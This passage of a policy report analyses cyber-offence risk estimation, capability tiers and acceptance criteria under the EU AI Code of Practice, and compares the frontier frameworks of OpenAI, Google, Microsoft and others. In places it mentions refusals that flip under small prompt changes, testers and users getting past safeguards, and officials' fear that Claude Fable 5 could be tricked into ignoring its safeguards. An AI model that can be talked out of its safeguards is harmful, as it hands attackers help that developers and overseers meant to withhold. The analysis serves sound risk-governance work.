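None of the ranges looks unreasonable, yet the highest result is thirty times the lowest. The extremes are less likely than the middle because they require every input to be low or every input to be high. Analysts often account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a distribution of possible losses, one of the formats the Code accepts.

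### Published models of cyber risk

Murray and colleagues use a more detailed version of the same calculation. For each of their nine scenarios, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. They break the probability of success down into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. Small improvements at each step can therefore make an attack much more likely to succeed. In a five-step attack, raising the chance of success at each step from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 33% to 59%.

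The hardest part is working out what a benchmark score implies for these inputs. No data set links the two, so Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. The experts considered increasingly difficult benchmark tasks and estimated how each input would change, for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, if a model could solve them. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated again.

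Because this took so much work, the human experts covered only one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. Both groups assessed the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

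With the best AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges these experts gave, which left out some of the very high losses in the baseline. The second reason is unrelated to AI's effect on attackers, so the decreases are weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous.

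The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve in response. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but a signatory could use the models' structure and replace the inputs with its own evidence, including evidence on how well its safeguards work.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add USD 67.9 billion in harm a year to the worldwide baseline of USD 500 billion, an increase of about 14%. About 73% of the added harm would come from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. As in the hospital example, the large annual total consists mostly of many smaller events, so they warn against treating it as evidence that any single incident would reach the USD 1 billion threshold in California's law.

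Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and worked backwards from the USD 500 billion total to set the baseline for each type of attack. They also left out the benefits of AI for defenders. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from the common attacks, the total added harm would fall to USD 30.7 billion. They are confident only that public access would add more than USD 1 billion a year in harm, which holds across the whole range of baselines. But that result still depends on their assumption about how much the model helps attackers, which changing the baseline doesn't test. The calculation is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting next year's losses.

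### Choosing between words and numbers

Measure 3.4 permits figures but does not require them. The signatory may present its estimate as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a matrix combining "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as the example in euros mentioned earlier.

It is hard to argue that the words "at least state-of-the-art" make figures compulsory, even now that researchers have published quantitative models. The same measure expressly allows qualitative estimates, and Murray and colleagues do not consider their own numbers ready for decisions. But the requirement does make it difficult to defend a score with no method behind it. A signatory that writes "moderate" should be able to explain which scenarios and evidence led to that rating, and why it didn't use a more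 advanced method.

There are good reasons to distrust precise figures. In the study by Murray and colleagues, one expert estimated a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. Combining such judgements in a simulation produces a smooth curve that can look more reliable than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that one risk may involve many interacting scenarios, and that there is little guidance on presenting them without settling too early on a simplified score. Verbal ratings have the same problem, since "moderate" leaves out even more detail than "EUR 250 million".

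An average can also hide the worst outcomes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act's definition of risk includes no rule for combining probability and severity. Multiplying them gives a 1% annual chance of a EUR 20 billion attack the same expected loss, EUR 200 million, as the four hospital attacks in the baseline. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies that severity should be considered first. They base this on the Act's rules for AI systems rather than general-purpose models, but the definition of risk is the same for both.

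Nobody can compare unquantified scores, because one signatory might call an added loss of EUR 50 million a year "moderate" while another uses the same word for EUR 5 billion. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the cyber thresholds that AI companies have published, arguing that terms such as "meaningful" and "significant" are open to subjective interpretation and can change in meaning as models improve. They recommend Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain factors influence one another and let analysts update the estimate when new evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues use the same technique and add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

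A company that reports numbers can still choose a flattering method. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and show that the estimate depends heavily on which event the probability describes. In the hospital example, the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by half, from 10% to 15%. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year was already above 98% without the model, so by that measure the model seems to make almost no difference. Both calculations are correct. An AI Office official who has the figures can see which event the company chose and redo the calculation, but can't do so if the company only calls the risk "moderate".

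For common crimes such as ransomware, where there is some evidence for a baseline, a signatory should therefore give a range in euros and list the assumptions behind it. For rare and extreme attacks, an average is a poor guide. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which a signatory could report separately. If the signatory has no sound basis for even a rough probability, a verbal estimate with reasons is more honest than an invented percentage.

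## Writing risk tiers and acceptance criteria for cyber offence

To decide whether an estimated cyber risk is acceptable, whether the estimate is in words or in euros, a signatory needs to have defined how much risk it will accept. It must do this in advance in its Framework, and for cyber offence it must use systemic risk tiers.

### What the Framework must contain

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires the signatory to define its tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The signatory decides everything else, including how many tiers to have, where the boundaries lie and which tests to use. The Code lets it add other metrics to a tier, such as a risk estimate, but it can't leave capability out. For example, "adds more than EUR 250 million a year to ransomware losses" is not a valid tier by itself, but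 it could become one if the signatory added the test result at which it expects that loss.

Under the Code's glossary, each tier corresponds to a level of systemic risk. A signatory therefore has to justify a tier by risk even though it defines the tier by capability, and risk can change while capability stays the same. A model would become less dangerous if hospitals across Europe replaced their old servers, and more dangerous if a gang began renting out ransomware cheaply, but its test score and tier would not change. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, whose lead author, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, makes the same criticism of capability thresholds in general: they are a proxy for risk and often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. The advantage of using capability is that a company can measure it before deciding whether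 to release a model.

Measure 1.1(2) lists what the Framework must say about acceptance:

- the acceptance criteria, including the tiers, how the signatory uses them and why they are right;
- in broad terms, the safety and security mitigations the signatory would need once a model reaches each tier;
- an estimate of when the signatory will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached;
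- whether outside bodies, including governments, have a say in the decision to go ahead, and if so how.

The justification is the hardest part to write. Under Measure 4.1(3), the signatory has to show how its use of the tiers "ensures" that the risk is acceptable. A rule such as "we do not release a Tier 3 model to the public" describes how the tiers work, but the signatory also has to explain why releasing a Tier 2 model is safe enough.

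In the earlier hospital example, the model added EUR 250 million a year to expected ransomware losses. Suppose the signatory puts models of that ability in Tier 2 and requires safeguards that keep four out of five attackers from getting useful help. The added loss would then fall to about EUR 50 million a year. The signatory can support each step so far with evidence, but it still has to explain why that loss is acceptable. Neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure to compare it with.

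A signatory must use tiers for cyber offence, even if it thinks no test captures what makes a model useful to criminals. Measure 4.1(1)(b) allows other acceptance criteria in place of tiers only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified systemic risks, which include cyber offence. The signatory can still add criteria on top of its tiers, such as a rule against release if outside testers get past the safeguards. It has more freedom with cyber harms outside the Code's definition. For example, if it found that crude mass phishing was a systemic risk to economic security, it could judge that risk without tiers, provided it showed that they were unsuitable.

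The signatory must also judge the overall systemic risk, because four risks that each look tolerable can be too much together. If each of the four specified risks had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 8%. They may well not be independent, because one system for detecting misuse often guards against several of them, and if it fails, all of those become more likely.

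Methods for adding up such different risks are immature. *Open Problems* notes that companies mostly decide risk by risk in their published frameworks and leave the total implicit, and it treats as unresolved whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Measure 4.1 seems to settle that question for signatories, because it requires each identified risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. Engineers in some other fields may accept an increase in one risk if they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much, but a signatory could not use a fall in biological risk to justify a high cyber risk.

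### The safety margin

When the signatory compares its test results with the tier boundaries, it must leave an "appropriate" safety margin that takes account of uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the mitigations. The Code does not say how large the margin should be.

Uncertainty about the sources of risk includes the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, for instance because users connect it to better tools. Uncertainty about the assessment includes the chance that testers missed some of what the model could do. Samwald and colleagues also mention the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If a signatory records what it predicted for each model and what people later found the model could do, then after a few releases it will have some evidence for the size of its margin.

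The effectiveness of mitigations is uncertain because attackers may get round them or switch them off. Tests can also easily overstate how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to a prompt's syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with such requests at rates of 5–20%. A signatory that has tested only one wording of each request therefore knows little about how often its model will refuse.

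The first two kinds of uncertainty concern the model's capability, so the signatory can allow for them by acting before the score reaches the boundary. Uncertainty about mitigations affects how much the signatory can rely on its safeguards. In the hospital example, if the signatory cautiously assumes that its safeguards will stop three out of five attackers instead of four, the added loss it has to justify doubles from EUR 50 million to EUR 100 million.

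Nuclear engineers also use the term "safety margin", and an OECD document distinguishes two uses. In one, the margin comes from the regulator setting the acceptance criterion conservatively enough to make the probability of failure negligible. The other also includes the distance between the plant's performance and that criterion. Under the Code, the signatory decides both how far below real danger to put the boundary and how far below that boundary a model must score, so even a generous margin may not protect anyone if the signatory puts the boundary in the wrong place.

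### A worked example with three tiers

Suppose a signatory bases its cyber tiers on one indicator, the share of twenty expert tasks that a model completes without human help. In each task, the model receives a copy of a widely used program with a serious, unpublished flaw. It succeeds if it finds the flaw and writes a working exploit. The flaws are unpublished because the model could have learned the answers to public ones in training.

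| Tier | What the model can do | Share of tasks solved | Mitigations required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with known tools and published flaws | Under 10% | Refusal training, basic monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | Sometimes finds and exploits new flaws | 10% to under 50% | Filters on exploit requests, monitoring of accounts, stronger protection against theft |
| 3 | Usually finds and exploits new flaws | 50% or more | No general release; access for vetted defenders only, with the strictest protection against theft |

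Under the signatory's rule, Tiers 1 and 2 are acceptable for general release once the mitigations are in place and have passed their own tests. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template Framework that follows a similar order. The company compares its results with the tiers and evaluates the mitigations against the measured level of risk. The percentages in the table are invented, and a real signatory would have to derive them from its scenarios.

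The new model solves six of the twenty tasks, a score of 30%. This looks comfortably inside Tier 2, but with so few tasks, a little luck can change the score a great deal. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson formula is a standard way to calculate it for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

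Here p is the score (0.30), n is the number of tasks (20) and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

The lower end is above 10%, so the model has reached Tier 2, but the test has not ruled out Tier 3 because the upper end is above 50%. The best single estimate is 30%, so it would be wrong to announce that the model has reached Tier 3. But a signatory that must leave a margin for error in its assessment shouldn't release the model as an ordinary Tier 2 model on this evidence. It can apply the Tier 3 mitigations or test further. The Code supports this approach, since its glossary lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance as ways to show that a test is sound.

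Suppose it runs a hundred tasks instead, and the model solves thirty. The score is still 30%, but the interval narrows to between 22% and 40%, and sampling error no longer prevents a Tier 2 decision. If the signatory's rule is that the upper end of the interval must stay below 50%, a model may solve at most five tasks out of twenty but up to forty out of a hundred. More thorough testing therefore allows a model to pass with a higher score, which gives the company a useful incentive to do it.

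The rule has to be in the Framework before the test, because otherwise a company could see the result and then choose the statistical method that lets the model pass. The interval above has two sides, with a 2.5% allowance for error at each end. A company could argue that only the upper end matters and put the whole 5% there, which is also a respectable method. For six tasks out of twenty, the upper limit is then 48% instead of 52%, and the model passes.

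An allowance for later gains changes the decision again. Suppose the signatory's previous model scored 12 percentage points higher on similar tasks six months after its release, once users had built better tools around it. Adding 12 points to the upper end of the hundred-task interval gives 52%, so the model no longer passes. With this allowance, a model could solve at most 28 of the hundred tasks and still pass, and this one solved 30.

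Under Measure 4.2, the signatory must act before going ahead if the risk is unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that the risk soon will be, so it can't release the model and promise to test it again in the spring. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also highlights this forward-looking duty. The signatory could limit which tools the model can use, restrict exploit-writing to vetted customers, or gather evidence that the new model will gain less than the old one did.

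The twenty tasks may still be a poor test. The Wilson formula treats them as independent samples of the work that attackers do, but if eight of them involve the same kind of web software, they provide less information than eight independent tasks would. The interval also does not account for the possibility that the testers gave the model poor tools, so the signatory needs a separate allowance for that. A real set of tiers would need several indicators, because a single one for finding and exploiting flaws misses other ways of enabling an attack, such as moving through a network after the first break-in.

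### Forecasting the next tier

In the example, Tier 2 is the highest tier that any of the signatory's models has reached, so the signatory must estimate when it will have a Tier 3 model. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

A forecast could start from past progress. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, scores rose by roughly three percentage points a month between May 2024 and July 2026. At that pace, a developer would go from a model that scores 30% to one that scores 50% in six or seven months. The signatory's own tasks are different, and progress on a benchmark is rarely steady, so a range of four to twelve months would be easier to defend than a single date. Signatories must also make their best efforts to gather information for these forecasts by monitoring models already on the market.

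The forecast matters because some mitigations, such as a system for vetting security researchers, take months to prepare. A written forecast also makes it harder to move a tier boundary unnoticed. If a company has told the AI Office that it expects to reach Tier 3 in March and then redefines Tier 3 in February, the timing alone is reason to ask for an explanation.

Companies may be reluctant to forecast when their models will reach the next tier, because the date reveals something about their plans. Recital (d) of the Code offers some reassurance, since the AI Office is to treat information about future developments as subject to change. The Code also lets signatories draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates that they produce with other providers. They could organise this through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, signatories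 set up the taskforce to help apply the Code coherently.

A pooled forecast doesn't reveal any single company's schedule, and it is less likely to reflect one company's wish to launch. But it can only show when the industry as a whole is likely to reach a given ability, while the Code calls for an estimate of when a particular signatory will pass its own tier. A developer ahead of its competitors could reach that tier well before the group's average date. Pooled forecasts are also hard to use while every company defines its tiers differently, unless the companies first agree on a common test.

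CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessment alongside pre-release tests. For cyber tiers, such information could show how much a model's abilities grow once customers have it. In the example, the figure for that growth was a guess based on a single earlier model.

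### How tiers go wrong

The best evidence on badly written tiers comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. The companies had published the frameworks after an international summit in Seoul in 2024, before the AI Office could enforce anything, and the scores measure what companies promise on paper, not what they do. The researchers add that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would score 54%, so the field's youth explains only part of the gap.

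The most common fault in a tier definition is an adjective that nobody can test. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. One check is to give the definition and a set of test results to two competent evaluators who don't know each other. If they could reasonably put the model in different tiers, the tier is not measurable in the sense Measure 4.1 requires. A numerical threshold such as "solves 50% of expert tasks" is just as vague if the company can decide afterwards which tasks are expert ones.

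A company may also move a boundary once a model has reached it. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, and without a record of the reasons, outsiders could not easily tell legitimate adaptation from retreat. Sometimes a company has to change a tier because a benchmark has become too easy or contains errors, but a new boundary just above the score of a model awaiting release is suspicious. Measure 1.3 requires every update of the Framework to include a changelog that explains what changed and why, with a version number and a date. A signatory with good reasons for a change could also score its older models on the new test, so that the AI Office can see whether the standard has fallen.

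Tier boundaries can also move without any revision. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without them, on the ground that its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for one company on one occasion, but *Open Problems* warns that if every developer measures itself against the others, total risk can rise step by step without anyone crossing a boundary. European transport regulators use a similar test, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, which keeps the standard steady or raises it, whereas comparison with the least careful competitor lowers it. A sign of this problem in a signatory's Framework is a tier whose meaning depends on what other companies have released.

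The rule about an unreached tier deals with a different fault. If a model has already reached the top tier, the scale can't show that the next model is more dangerous, and the Framework contains no plan for it. A signatory can easily detect this fault by comparing its latest results with its highest boundary. It could also easily hide the fault by adding a top tier so extreme that no model will reach it for years, such as the ability to disable every power grid in Europe in a day. That would satisfy the wording of Measure 4.1 but leave a huge range of ability in the tier below. The forecast helps to expose such a tier, because a signatory that expects to take many years to reach its next tier, while its test scores double every few months, has probably drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

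Finally, a tier may have no consequence. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies listed safeguards without saying which capability level each applied to, while others described safeguards in detail for their lower tiers but not for their highest. No company scored above 10% on measurable standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for testers trying to bypass them. Many avoided firm commitments by using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". One way to find a tier with no consequence is to delete it from the Framework and ask whether the company's obligations would change.

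The Code is weakest on this last fault. Measure 1.1(2)(b) requires only a "high-level description" of the mitigations at each tier, which a few general sentences could satisfy. The strongest reason to write a figure such as "outside testers succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts" is the duty in Measure 4.1(3) to justify the tiers. A signatory cannot show that its tiers keep risk acceptable without saying how well the safeguards have to work.

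### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Even a signatory that avoids all these faults chooses the limit by which the AI Office will judge it. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) describes providers as assessing risks against "their own pre-determined acceptance criteria". Many people would find this arrangement strange in any other dangerous industry. A developer bears the cost of a delayed launch, while other people bear most of the damage from a cyber-attack, so even an honest developer has a reason to set the limit too high.

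In the United Kingdom's nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems*, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These levels resemble a set of three tiers, but unlike in the Code, the boundaries are probabilities of harm itself, and the regulator sets them. The operator has to show where its plant falls. US aviation has a single, much stricter figure for failures that would prevent a safe landing, one in a billion per flight-hour, which the regulator also sets.

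Levy and Perl want to bring this division of labour to AI. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies, and that statistical tests then establish whether a system stays below it. They argue that current practice mixes up a value judgement (how much failure society should tolerate) with an engineering question (how often the system fails). Their tests are of little use for cyber offence because they measure a system's own errors under random disturbances and expressly exclude malicious attacks, whereas a criminal misusing a model will keep trying until something works. But their argument that a public authority should make the value judgement doesn't depend on these tests.

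Defenders of the Code can reply that regulators don't yet know enough to fix a number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found thresholds based on evaluation results promising but saw practical problems with them. The history of cyber benchmarks supports this caution, since a maximum Cybench score written into law in 2024 would already be obsolete. Developers also know their models better than anyone, and regulators may learn from their different approaches which tiers work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examined more than 40 regulatory documents and found detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessment, but too little even in the way of practical help in carrying it out.

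This reply is convincing for the boundaries between capability tiers, which are technical and go out of date quickly, but much less so for the amount of harm that society should tolerate. Deciding whether a 1% annual chance of a EUR 20 billion cyber-attack is acceptable doesn't require knowing how a language model works, and an AI company has no special expertise in the question. The main obstacle is that a limit on harm is hard to enforce without a reliable way to convert a test score into a probability. Nuclear and aviation regulators can rely on long records of how components fail, but published estimates for AI-assisted attacks still vary by a factor of ten or more, so a developer could often meet an official limit by choosing favourable assumptions.

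A public limit would still have some value under these conditions, because each company would have to defend its assumptions against the same figure. Agreeing on which risks to track and how to measure them is a more modest step that is available sooner. The California report recommends this, ideally with third-party audits so that every developer faces the same conditions. The AI Office could ask all signatories to report results on one shared set of cyber tasks, while letting each decide which score is too high. If one signatory set its limit at 30% and another at 70%, officials could see the difference and ask the second to explain it.

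## The cyber tiers that signatories have written

An official could not make that comparison using the frameworks that companies have published. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all explain how they judge a model's cyber abilities, but none publishes a score at which a model enters a cyber tier. They rely on verbal descriptions, which differ enough that the same model could be placed in different tiers by different companies.

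### What the public can read

Measure 10.2 of the Code requires a signatory to publish a summary of its Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose commercial secrets, but the AI Office receives the full text. A tier that looks vague in public may therefore have test scores attached in the AI Office's version.

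Some of the public documents exist because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves as both its framework under that law and the public summary of the Framework it keeps under the Code (OpenAI, 2026). The company also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and goes beyond legal requirements in places.

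Anthropic also separates its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic, the framework covers cyber offence, sorts models into tiers by capability, and serves other regulatory requirements as well as California's. That makes it the closest public counterpart to a Framework under the Code. The announcement doesn't describe the tiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, remains the voluntary policy.

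Google DeepMind uses version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and updates a version from a year earlier. Amazon's public text is undated and refers to the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June and replaced one from December 2025.

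Mistral, the best-known European developer among the signatories, appears to have published no framework. Measure 10.2 may permit this, and the AI Office may hold an unpublished one. The gap matters because Mistral builds cyber tools. The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported in May that the company was preparing a model for banks that couldn't use Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that existing technology, including his company's, could already detect vulnerabilities, and called the discussion about Mythos "fear-mongering". Without a published scale, outsiders can't check where Mistral's models would stand. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last on safety and also gave xAI a failing grade, although these grades cover general safety practices rather than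 cyber tiers.

### The tiers side by side

The columns below follow the Code's requirements for a Framework.

| Company and date | Cyber tiers by capability | Indicator | Mitigations at each tier | Acceptance rule and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | **Tier 1:** help equal to public resources, or technical help with known attack methods. **Tier 2:** removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. **Tier 3:** develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a general goal | Tests with preset performance levels, which the framework doesn't give | None listed by tier; safeguards in proportion to capability | Remaining risk must be acceptable; OpenAI has counted a tier as reached when it couldn't rule this out |
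| Anthropic, by January 2026 | Tiers that cover cyber offence; boundaries not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 | **Cyber uplift level 1:** enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "Early warning" tests and alert thresholds, without scores | A recommended level of protection against theft; misuse safeguards chosen case by case | Below the level, acceptable; at the level, acceptable if safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. Alert thresholds give a buffer |
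| Microsoft, February 2026 | **Low:** gathers public information. **Medium:** partly automates simple attacks for beginners. **High:** helps low-to-medium-skilled attackers carry out highly disruptive attacks. **Critical:** helps beginners exploit major flaws, or experts defeat hardened targets by novel means | General benchmarks first, then cyber tests; thresholds in words | Further review and stronger measures at High and Critical | Safeguards must bring the rating down to Low or Medium |
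| Amazon, undated | **Critical Capability Threshold:** helps a moderately skilled attacker find new, valuable flaws and automate attacks on them | Benchmarks, expert attacks and uplift studies, without scores | Safety and security measures once a model reaches the threshold | No release until the safeguards are adequate; senior leaders decide |
| Mistral | No known public framework | None known | None known | None known |
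| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Refers to tiers but lists none for cyber | Unnamed benchmarks | Refusal training, filters and monitoring, not by tier | Remaining risk must be acceptable, with an unspecified margin |

Google and Amazon each set a single cyber threshold. This keeps the decision simple, but the AI Office learns little about a model that is approaching the threshold. Google tried to fix this problem elsewhere in its framework. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for lesser but still significant risks, according to an update to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). It has one such level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyber.

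Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a company with a single cyber tier has to write a second once a model reaches the first. This applies to Google, whose only cyber tier is Cyber uplift level 1, and to Amazon, which also has one threshold.

None of the indicators would let an outsider assign a model to a tier. Microsoft comes closest to explaining its procedure. It first runs general benchmarks, including tests of reasoning and advanced software engineering, and only models with frontier-level results get dedicated cyber testing. It picks benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, which guards against tests that have become too easy. This screen is weak because skill at mathematics or ordinary programming is an indirect sign of skill at hacking. Microsoft accepts this and plans to move to more direct tests as they mature.

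Google sets alert thresholds below its critical level, so that a model triggers an analysis before it becomes dangerous. If Google then finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the test turned out to be easier than real attacks. But Google doesn't publish the threshold, so outsiders can't tell when it changes or ask why.

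OpenAI uses low test scores to help show that a model has not reached a tier, but it doesn't accept a high score as proof that a model has, because tests are easier than real targets in ways that are hard to measure. A high score leads to closer examination by experts and outside evaluators. OpenAI also treats the best performance its testers obtain as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, since users may later get more out of it. Both rules fit the Code's requirement for a safety margin, although OpenAI never says how large the margin is.

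The public texts give the least detail on safeguards. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists none by tier. Its *Preparedness Framework* is a little more specific. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and for a Critical model it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release. For models that reach its cyber threshold, Google recommends a level of protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It acknowledges that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that defenders will adapt and that stronger protection would hold back innovation too much. This is one of the few judgements about how much risk society should bear that any of the companies states openly.

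Microsoft has the clearest acceptance rule. If its testers rate a model High or Critical, Microsoft can release it only after safeguards lower the rating to Low or Medium. If they can't, Microsoft stops development and deployment. Executives must also find that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The problem is that Microsoft uses the same scale to rate what a model can do and what users can get it to do. A model that can write zero-day exploits keeps that ability after Microsoft trains it to refuse. Its rating falls because users can no longer reach the ability, and should rise again if someone finds a way around the refusals.

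Google's acceptance rule allows comparison with less careful rivals, which *Open Problems* warns against. Google recognises part of the problem, since it expects its recommended protections against theft to be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

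xAI's framework changed the most between versions. In December 2025, xAI (2025) named Cybench and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge as its cyber benchmarks. It reported that outside testers had found its models less capable than a human professional at attacks that chain many exploits together, so it relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help with reconnaissance, exploit development and running a campaign, and it added moderation filters and monitoring to its cyber safeguards.

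The new version describes the risk in more alarming terms but is less specific about how to measure it. It names no cyber benchmark. xAI had good reason to drop Cybench, which had become too easy, but replaced it with nothing that an outsider could check. The text uses more of the Code's vocabulary than the old one did, including "systemic risk" and "risk tiers". Two consecutive sentences on acceptance match OpenAI's framework of the month before word for word. They include the promise to review the risk tiers for each category, but xAI's document, unlike OpenAI's, contains no tiers.

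### Casualty and money figures

Of the seven companies, only OpenAI clearly uses figures for deaths and damage in its current public framework. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The figures match those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, except that California counts serious injuries along with deaths.

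OpenAI uses these figures only to help determine which harms its framework covers. They don't appear in its cyber tiers or in its rule for accepting risk. The definition is also open-ended, since it contains the word "including", and OpenAI repeats the Code's own description of cyber offence alongside it, so a smaller attack can still count.

In the hospital example, each successful ransomware attack cost EUR 50 million, far below $1 billion. Yet a model that lets a small gang run many more such attacks may well belong in OpenAI's Tier 2, because it removes a bottleneck to scaling them. If OpenAI used the $1 billion figure as a tier boundary, it would miss this risk.

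In its December framework, xAI quoted the Californian definition in full and promised to focus on requests that posed a risk of that size. It also set two numerical acceptance criteria, neither of which concerned cyber-attacks. Its models had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The June version contains none of these figures for deaths, money or test results.

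The two criteria are closer to what the Code calls for than the casualty figures are, because a developer can test a model against them before release. They also show that a precise number may set a weak standard, since few people would call a model honest if it lied slightly less than half the time.

Microsoft and Amazon use no casualty or damage figures. Google defines its cyber level by harm "at severe scale" but gives no figure there, so readers have to interpret "severe" for themselves.

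### Two decisions in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide in 2026 what to do with a model that was unusually good at hacking.

It is unclear which tier of Anthropic's compliance framework Claude Mythos Preview was in when the company restricted access to it in April. Epoch AI's June 2026 review put the model's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, which supports some extra caution. But the review doesn't show how much more damage attackers would do with the model, and defenders would gain only about seven months if other developers catch up at the usual pace.

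An access tier that keeps a model from criminals can also keep it from banks. According to The Star, European institutions still largely lacked access to the restricted model in May, which raised fears of a security gap between Europe and the United States.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Days later, it shut down its latest models worldwide after national security orders from the US government, according to *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report in Arab News. Officials feared that users could trick Fable 5 into ignoring its safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns about the models with the administration.

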